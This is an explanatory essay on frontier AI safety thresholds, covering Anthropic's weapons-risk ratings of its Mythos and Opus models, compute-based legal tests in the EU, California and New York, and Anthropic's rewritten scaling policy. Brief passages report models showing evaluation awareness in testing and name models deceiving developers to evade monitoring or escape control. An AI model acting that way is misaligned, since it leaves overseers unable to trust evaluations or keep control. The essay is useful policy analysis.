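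There is also some evidence that people ask for this kind of help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covered misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The Florida radio station WDBO reported that the cases included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, and a request for help making a virus more harmful. Such cases show that *N*, the number of people who try, is not zero, but they can't show whether the model would have made a difference.

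### The August change to CB-2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, included an updated threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reasons that the main obstacle to a new weapon is that very few people know how to design one, and that a model able to do their work would remove that obstacle.

The new wording is easier to test, because a company can compare a model's work with an expert's. It is also narrower, because it could miss a model that helps a team's existing experts without replacing any of them, for instance by letting them try many more designs. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to focus on the expertise route but worried about ignoring all the others. He also argued that a company should need much stronger reasons than usual to loosen a rule shortly before a decision under it. Anthropic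 released Mythos 5.1 less than three weeks after the report. The company might have reached the same judgement under the old wording, but changing a threshold so close to a release makes it less useful as a commitment.

The August report also estimated probabilities, which the companies' ratings had almost never done. Anthropic broke a catastrophe with a novel weapon into three steps, and Mowshowitz gives the figures. A given group has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, an attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used in a decade, on purpose or by accident. Estimates of the overall risk ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. For a single group, multiplying the three lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500, so both ends of the overall range fit a world with about 10 such groups.

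Mowshowitz considered several of these numbers too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. His best objection was that an attempt's chance of success must depend on how much AI helps, which is the whole subject of CB-2. A company can use an estimate to show that novel weapons are worth worrying about, which few people dispute, but it can't show whether its latest model has made them more likely unless the estimate separates the risk with the model from the risk without it.

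### Why Anthropic placed its models below CB-2

Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It assessed the model with exercises involving human experts and two automated tests, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether an altered virus shell would still package its contents.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold but found the evidence thin. Most of the evidence came from experts who concluded that the model lacked strategic judgement, original ideas of expert quality and a reliable sense of when its technical advice was sound. There may have been fewer than 10 of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the overall impression.

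The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. From token prices and researchers' pay, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to 10 times the model's resources. Plotting the score against the token allowance would show whether more thinking still raised the score.

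The reviewers' most serious complaint was that no outsider had checked the biological finding. Anthropic had let third parties test a version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as autonomy, but disclosed no such check for biology. There are good reasons to keep details of weapons research confidential, but the reviewers argued that an assessor could see the private evidence, question the company and publish only a conclusion, as the biosecurity group SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

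Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reached the same result by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Such a comparison is reasonable for one small step, but over a series of them each model looks much like the one before, and any error in the first judgement passes to all the later ones.

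### The Mythos 5.2 exercise

The most detailed evidence on CB-2 concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete one of two demanding research tasks with the model's help and write a report. One task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the results in his review of the system card.

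| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Said the bacteriophage task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 participants |
| Said the same of the rare-earth task | 14 of 16 participants |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

If a working day is eight hours, the graders estimated that the model had cut about 120 hours of work to 16. Their estimate was nearly twice as high as it had been for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier.

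Yet a feasibility score of 3 suggests that a team following even the best plan would probably fail. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. It cited papers with only a superficial connection to the problem and mistook minor variations on existing work for discoveries. A competent team can already read papers and run software, so it would need a rare expert mainly for that judgement.

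The two sets of results are compatible because participants were describing how much work they could get through, while the graders were assessing whether the outcome would succeed. Under the August wording, the graders' feasibility assessments are the better guide, and they support Anthropic's decision. Participants who said a task would have been "impossible" without the model were also only giving an opinion, since they never tried it that way.

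However, teams reported serious operational problems, some of them caused by the products and tools around the model. A team with better software might have scored higher with the same model, so the low scores are not an upper limit. Testers also have to consider whether a model is behaving normally. Help Net Security reported that remarks about possibly being evaluated appeared more often in output from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

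Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have led to the opposite decision. The scores go up with each model, and each time the company decides they haven't gone up enough. He doubted this method would give warning before a model appeared whose users had found a way around its weaknesses.

Anthropic could reply that expert judgement of an unfamiliar plan is hard to reduce to a number, and that a bad number can mislead, as the unreachable upper cut-off in the 2025 planning trial showed. But Anthropic had published that cut-off, so outsiders could find the flaw. For Mythos 5.2, nobody can say whether a feasibility score of 4 would have changed the rating, or whether a 7 would have been needed.

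## Training compute as a legal test of risk (2024 to 2026)

Outsiders can't check the expert judgements behind a rating like the one Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York chose a cruder test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, namely how much arithmetic went into training it. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimal points. A common rule of thumb for language models is

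operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Each one is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when training corrects the model.

### The legal lines

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could have wide effects across the European market. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, unless the company shows otherwise.

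In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required developers to report to the government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but *California SB 53* (2025) uses the same number, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

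The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applied to developers based on how much they had spent on computing. JD Supra noted that it also explicitly covered some models trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced these tests with California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match SB 53 almost word for word and no longer mention models trained on another model's output.

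### Why reasoning models strain a compute test

A compute threshold works if models trained with more computation are also more capable. That was roughly true while companies improved their models mainly by using more parameters and data in pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This computation counts towards the legal totals. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, includes all methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". But reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability while adding little to the total. Users can then let the finished model use more computation on each answer, which raised the test scores of OpenAI's first reasoning models. That computation doesn't count because it isn't training.

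The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. It later reported that turning V3 into DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025, took about 147,000 more, an increase of about 5%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 79.8%.

R1 can also be compared with a model on the other side of the EU line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

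6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Adding 5% for R1's further training gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴, if the chips did as much arithmetic per hour in both stages. The scores below come from DeepSeek's own reports on V3 and R1. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

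| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU line? | Yes | No | No |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1% | 59.1% | 71.5% |

R1 does much better than Llama on both tests, although Llama's training compute was almost four times the legal threshold and R1's was about a third of it. Even with ten times as much reasoning training, R1's total would have been only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

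Reasoning training explains only part of the gap. V3 already beat Llama with less than a tenth of the computation, because it had a more efficient design and benefited from five more months of progress in training methods. Scores on mathematics and science questions are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the example shows that a compute threshold can rank two models in the wrong order of general ability, which is a problem in itself because only models above the threshold are presumed to be highly capable.

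The same thing seems to have happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released less than six months before it, because OpenAI was getting better returns from reasoning training than from more pre-training. OpenAI has published neither figure. It nevertheless raised its CBRN rating from Medium for GPT-4.5 to a precautionary High for GPT-5. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, since reasoning training also requires a lot of compute as companies do more of it. If Epoch is right, training compute at the largest companies may follow capability more closely again.

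That wouldn't help with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. The $5 million minimum in the first version of New York's law would probably have missed a project this cheap too. A month after R1's release, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation, reinforcement learning and general efficiency gains as undermining the EU's compute threshold.

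### The case for compute as a first filter

Companies have to plan a model's training compute in advance, so they can estimate it before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total before the main pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep tracking compute, because later training may push the total above it. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate.

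Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company that makes little effort to draw out its model's capabilities will get a reassuring test result, but the amount of compute used in training will be the same. California has asked its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

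Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would keep compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". They rank compute as the least accurate and least expensive measure, followed by benchmarks and then direct tests of dangerous abilities. This seems the right use for compute. If it only decides who has to run the expensive tests, the developer of a harmless model above the line just has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious mistake, and reasoning training makes it more likely. For now the problem is probably greatest with smaller developers and distilled models, since companies at the frontier tend to cross the EU line anyway.

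The EU's threshold is also starting to cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more models like R1. Relying more on capability would avoid this trade-off. However, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned in an internal note to prioritise a review of the compute threshold and postpone work on the criteria for systemic risk.

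### Designation and modified models

The Commission can already classify a model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors it must consider, including the model's size, training data, computation, types of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model like R1 could qualify on these grounds. But the Commission would have to notice the model and justify designating it, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

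A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. "Most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, so a model that would have qualified two years earlier may no longer qualify.

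If a model's original developer keeps training it, the Commission counts the additional training as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. When the company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations instead.

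The Commission chose a third because it expected that much extra training to change a model significantly. Reasoning training can change a model significantly with far less compute. An outside company that trained DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have used about 5% of the original compute and doubled the model's score on the mathematics test. The one-third figure is only "indicative", so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third and says its approach may change.

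### What a covered developer must do

In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. Developers who release the weights freely are not exempt.

The two state laws work mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards follow, and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can appear in a system card. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

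Neither state sets the capability thresholds or forbids companies to release models that cross them. But in California, and in New York from 2027, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the attorney general can enforce policies that used to be voluntary. The company still writes its framework and can change it if it explains why. A promise as vague as OpenAI's about "meaningful" help to novices would also be hard to enforce in court.

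California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Both require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that lost its most dangerous model to criminals might not have to report the theft until after an attack. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

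### What counts as a catastrophe

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
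- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Information doesn't count if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

These figures are far lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company can therefore rate a model below High in good faith and still have to deal with a risk from it that the law defines as catastrophic. The statutes come closer to a risk threshold than most company policies do because they specify an amount of harm, but they give no probability and leave the courts to decide what "material" means.

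The cyber provision seems to exclude a break-in in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because the criminal is providing human oversight. OpenAI's High level, by contrast, would cover a model that made such attacks much easier to scale up. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also point out that SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. They use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. A model that added a tenth to that through thousands of small thefts would do $50 billion of damage without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

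### Enforcement so far

By the autumn of 2026, neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a penalty under the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models or under SB 53. The AI Act duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, according to EUbusiness. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The best-known accusation under it, that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group, and OpenAI disputes it. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

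The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Both states penalize only large developers for breaking these rules, so a small company that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents but would not be fined under either law for failing to do so.

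## Anthropic rewrites its policy and researchers compare the labs' thresholds (February to August 2026)

State laws can hold large developers to their own safety frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks now has legal consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the policy that many other companies had modelled theirs on. Anthropic dropped the earlier policy's central promise, to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough.

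### What Anthropic still promises

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 instead lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic does not commit itself to carrying out the second list alone.

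Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July. The table summarises both lists from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
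| Help with novel weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security against theft by states |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
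| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test the models' alignment, and publish an externally reviewed report | Make a strong argument covering top-tier states, the company's own insiders (including its chief executive) and the models themselves |

The two lists nearly match for known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation there. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, but the protections it promises for itself are modelled on ASL-3, which it designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

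Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, each report covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also state when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models would create much the same risk anyway. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve it.

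The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its paid bug-reporting programme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, having compared an automated system with programmes it ran between April and September. A public target can evidently speed up safety work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic both chose this target and judged whether it had been met.

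### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when a model crossed one of its thresholds, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. But it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results came in.

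This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade anyone, but not why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, since its precautionary ratings of 2025 had already dealt with ambiguity by adding safeguards in cases of doubt. The argument about competition explains that decision better. If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also saw little prospect of US federal regulation that would make all developers pause together.

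Anthropic also expected that some future safeguards would be beyond any single company. Its example was the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called this level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher ASLs so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it considered that contrary to the spirit of the policy.

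The old promise also had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the exception was much broader, and under it Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if other developers were lax, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker requirements and tightens them if other developers tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

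Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither situation is likely in a close race between companies that keep their security arrangements secret. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither promise applies.

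### What the old promise was worth

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model that posed unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious. They doubted that anyone would react as strongly if Anthropic admitted in a report that the risk was too high and released the model anyway.

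Many people had also believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of those people now have less reason to trust the new commitments. Other companies may follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without copying its reports and roadmap.

Williams and Freund nevertheless thought that Anthropic had chosen the best of three options by openly dropping the promise and publishing more about its risks. If it had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk. They also noted that companies have a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when crossing it requires an expensive safeguard, and that removing this penalty might lead companies to rate their models more honestly.

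Anthropic could instead have kept the promise for the safeguards it can provide alone. It has run ASL-3 protections since May 2025 at a cost it calls reasonable. A promise to withdraw a model if those protections failed would have added little burden and would not have depended on any rival. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

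In April, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By November 2026 it had done so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Critics were therefore wrong to think that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise. But the policy gave no way to predict the delay, and it does not oblige the company to pause again.

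Anthropic also still does most of the checking itself. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers of the public version can't judge the conclusions. Since late April the trust can demand a review in other cases. Anthropic went further than this minimum when it let METR examine part of the August 2026 Risk Report with access to the private version and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. The review was a real outside check, because METR disagreed in public, but in most cases Anthropic decides whether to invite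 one.

### No preset tests and no cybersecurity threshold

Version 3 does not specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't specify them in advance while AI is developing so quickly. In October 2024, the company replaced preset tests with a requirement to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic said that a fixed list might miss new dangers or raise needless alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

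These are good reasons not to fix the tests years ahead, but Anthropic could still announce them a week before each round of testing, along with the results that would lead it to raise the rating. That would have answered Mowshowitz's complaint about the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Version 2.2 had named advanced cyberattacks as an ability that could pose serious risks, but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 removed that reference, along with those to radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation and guessed that Anthropic now thought these dangers unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities and restricts cybersecurity help in Claude Fable, but Anterola and colleagues observe that the policy would not require it to add safeguards, whatever the test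 results.

### Do thresholds loosen as models approach them?

Critics of several companies complain that a company sets a threshold while its models are far from it, then redefines the threshold or weakens the accompanying safeguards as the models get close. A rule that changes whenever it is about to apply doesn't constrain anyone. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite is one example, since it dropped persuasion and narrowed the definition of danger from novel weapons. There are more examples from Anthropic, because it publishes a dated list of its changes.

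| Anthropic's change | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: drops the promise to define warning tests for each ASL before building models at the one below | Seven weeks before it released Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025: no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before it released Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026: removes the threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Two weeks after it wrote that ruling out this threshold was increasingly difficult |
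| 26 May 2026: redefines CB-2 | Three months before it released Mythos 5.1 |
| 8 July 2026: redefines the automated-research threshold | One week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed its models |

The CB-2 entry makes that change look somewhat better than it does in the August Risk Report alone. The new definition had been in force for about 14 weeks when Anthropic applied it to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic released other strong models during that time.

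In their defence, the companies say they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the abilities in question, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's early rules are good evidence for this, and keeping them all unchanged would not have made anyone safer. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, but it later concluded that a model at that level wouldn't need them. It had also promised a sixfold safety buffer that its testers did not know how to calculate, and full tests every three months, which left too little time to improve the tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step.

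In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so not every revision loosened its policy. It justified the change to insider security by arguing that the danger from known biological weapons depends on large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from a theft by one of a few employees.

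So each change needs its own assessment, including whether the new rule is easier to measure or only harder to reach. By that test, the worst change was the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced it with a threshold based on a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which is much harder to reach. The new threshold isn't easier to measure, since Anthropic had to clarify it in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

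Anthropic replaced the old duty with Risk Reports, which continue the reports on sabotage risk it had already begun to publish for its strongest models. But the critics are right about the pattern, and better knowledge of measurement explains only part of it. A company could answer much of the suspicion by rating its next few models under both the old and new wording. If the ratings were the same, the timing of the change would hardly matter.

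Anthropic's dated list at least makes this argument possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without such lists outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

### The thresholds side by side

The next table shows paraphrased thresholds from four American developers. Anthropic's are from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Meta's are from the first version of its framework, from February 2025, which it has since revised.

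| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices make a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lets people of low or moderate skill make weapons of medium impact |
| Novel biological weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | CB-2: can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | No separate threshold | Lets highly skilled people develop high-impact weapons with new properties |
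| Cybersecurity | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Automates a break-in to a company network with best-practice defences |
| AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress (for example, doubles it), or automates any research team's work | None |
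| Consequence | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Anthropic's own plan and a Risk Report | Stronger security, and a safety case before release | High: no release. Critical: development stops. Both apply until safeguards lower the risk |

The companies describe similar dangers in biology, but so vaguely that an auditor could not use the table to show that a model had crossed one company's threshold but not another's.

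In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. If a model could break into most company networks by itself, but software makers used it to fix their flaws first, OpenAI would still have to rate it High. Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the model added little expected harm and had not reached the threshold. Anterola and colleagues think these two thresholds are close enough to reconcile, because both concern large-scale attacks on defended targets. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

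OpenAI and Meta both use the rating "High" but treat the models that receive it differently. OpenAI may release a High model once it has added safeguards, without changing its rating. Meta calls a model High if it gives significant help towards a catastrophe without making one possible, and keeps the model in-house until the rating falls. Meta's Critical level covers only a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its own model did not qualify if a rival's product could already do the same. Anthropic ruled out this kind of reasoning in 2023 by excluding other companies' models from its baseline.

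Under the August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's company, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test that pressures models to lie. Outsiders could check both figures, which is an advantage. But the figures describe how the model behaves with its safeguards on, not what it can do, so a model that could teach a novice to make a virus would pass if it refused often enough.

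The best-known Chinese framework was published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. It defines red lines, which a model must not cross, and yellow lines, which give early warning. Developers may release a model below the yellow line as usual, and one between the lines with added controls. If a model is beyond a red line, they should suspend its development or release. The framework covers biology, cybersecurity and AI research, as well as persuasion and deception by the model. The laboratory tested models that summer and found none beyond a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Most stayed below the yellow lines for self-replication and deception, but certain reasoning models did not.

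### Counts and grades

METR has compared 12 companies' published policies to see which elements they share. Anterola and colleagues give its results:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| How often the company will test | 9 of 12 |
| Some means of accountability | 12 of 12 |

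This count covers what the policies mention, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one. METR stressed that every policy was different despite the common elements.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, tried to judge how much the companies' safety frameworks commit them to doing. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, its researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They recorded the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

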